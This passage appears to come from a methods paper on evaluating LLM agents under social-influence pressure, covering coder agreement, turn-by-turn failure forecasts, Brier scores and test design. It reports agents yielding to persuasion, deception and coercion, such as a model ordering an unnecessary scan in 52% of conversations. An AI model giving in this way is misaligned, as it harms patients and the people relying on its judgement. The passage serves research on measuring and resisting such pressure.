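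Agreement scores can be misleading when labels are very common or rare. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a researcher and a language model agreed closely on several techniques, but kappa was zero or undefined because nearly every conversation contained them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), agreement between two experts on techniques in AI replies was 0.85 when common techniques counted for more, but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. A study should therefore report, for each label, how often it occurs and how well coders agree on it.

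Coders generally agree more easily on whether the model gave in than on which tactic was used. Two doctors who read 95 of the conversations in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on whether the model gave in with a kappa of 0.94. Weak predictions in such a study would therefore probably come from unreliable tactic labels, or from tactics having similar effects, rather than from disagreement about the outcome.

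### Whether the label improves a forecast

To test whether a tactic's category helps predict failure, researchers can forecast failure using only the model, the task and the number of turns, then add the category and see whether the forecast becomes more accurate.

The number of turns needs some care, because a conversation often ends when the agent fails. Its total length then partly reveals the outcome. The forecast should instead predict, at each turn, whether an agent that has not yet failed will fail now. A simple version is

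$$\log\frac{p_{mkt}}{1-p_{mkt}} = a_m + b_k + c_t,$$

where $p_{mkt}$ is the probability that model $m$ fails on task $k$ at turn $t$, and $a_m$, $b_k$ and $c_t$ are numbers estimated from past conversations. The second forecast adds a term $d_g$ for the category $g$ of the latest message. A third could let the effect of the category differ between models, which the results of Smith and colleagues suggest is necessary.

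The researchers would then try these forecasts on conversations that they had not used to estimate the numbers. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). If $B_0$ is the score without the category and $B_1$ the score with it, the improvement is

$$1 - \frac{B_1}{B_0}.$$

Peng and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation. Suppose a forecaster knows only one fact about each conversation and predicts the average failure rate for the group of conversations that share it. Compared with always predicting the overall rate of 36%, this reduces the squared error by a fraction equal to the variance between the group averages divided by $0.36 \times 0.64$.

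| What the forecaster knows | Range of failure rates | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The tactic | 35.1% to 39.3% | 0.1% |
| The medical request | 27.2% to 44.0% | 2% |
| The model | 0% to 100% | 44% |

Knowing the model was extremely useful, while knowing the tactic was almost worthless, since even the 0.1% is no more than we would expect by chance. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of all three forecasts because the same conversations were used to calculate the averages and to test them. Knowing both the model and the request could also help, because GPT-5 never gave in to requests for opioids or antibiotics but ordered the unnecessary scan in 52% of conversations.

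Knowing which of Smith and colleagues' broad categories applies improves predictions modestly, but much more than knowing which of the five tactics a patient used. If neutral runs end in approval 8% of the time, the pooled effects imply that knowing whether the influencer is persuading, deceiving or coercing reduces squared error by about 4% to 6%, depending on which of the two effects one uses. This estimate assumes that the forecaster knows the category for certain, which is probably optimistic given the agreement figures. It also does not show how much the category adds once the model and task are known.

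A proper test has to keep related conversations together, either in the data used to build the forecast or in the data used to test it. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, each first answer contributes eight observations to the regression because different follow-up messages branch from it. If those branches were split between building and testing, the forecast could look good just because it was built with data from the same first answer. The audit study handles a similar problem by grouping the branches when it calculates the uncertainty of its estimates.

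The coders also shouldn't see how the target responded. If they know that the target gave in, they may be more likely to call the message manipulative, and the label would then seem to predict the failure even though knowing about the failure had influenced the label. One of the automated graders in Smith and colleagues' study read the whole transcript, including the target's decisions, so its labels would be unsuitable for this test.

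Categories can also differ in strength. If every threat in a study is severe and every appeal to guilt is mild, a difference between the categories may only reflect how forceful the messages are. *Correction or Manipulation?* addresses this by changing a single clause in an otherwise identical message and having four people rate the pressure it creates. The reliability of their average rating was 0.97, which implies about 0.88 for a single rater. People may therefore agree more easily on how much pressure a message applies than on what kind it is. Researchers should forecast failure from the strength rating alone before adding the category.

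*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) offers another useful design. A user pushes an answer over three turns, in wording that becomes more direct each time but is identical in every condition. The conditions differ only in the opening before that wording, which contains one of eight logical fallacies or one of four emotional framings. In one condition there is no opening, and the user just repeats the claim. Any difference in results between conditions is then due to the opening or to chance. This design works less well for threats, because a realistic threat also changes what will happen if the agent refuses.

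Finally, the researchers must choose which conversations to hold back for the test. If the letting company keeps using the same model, it can test the forecast on new messages to that model, and the model's past failure rate will probably account for most of the forecast's accuracy. If the company switches to a new model, it won't have a past failure rate to use. The researchers should then build the forecast from all the models but one, test it on the conversations with that one, and repeat this for each model in turn. A category might add more to this forecast because there is less other information to use, but only if it affects the new model in roughly the same way as the old ones. Sonnet's response to lies in the privacy reviews shows that this assumption can fail badly.
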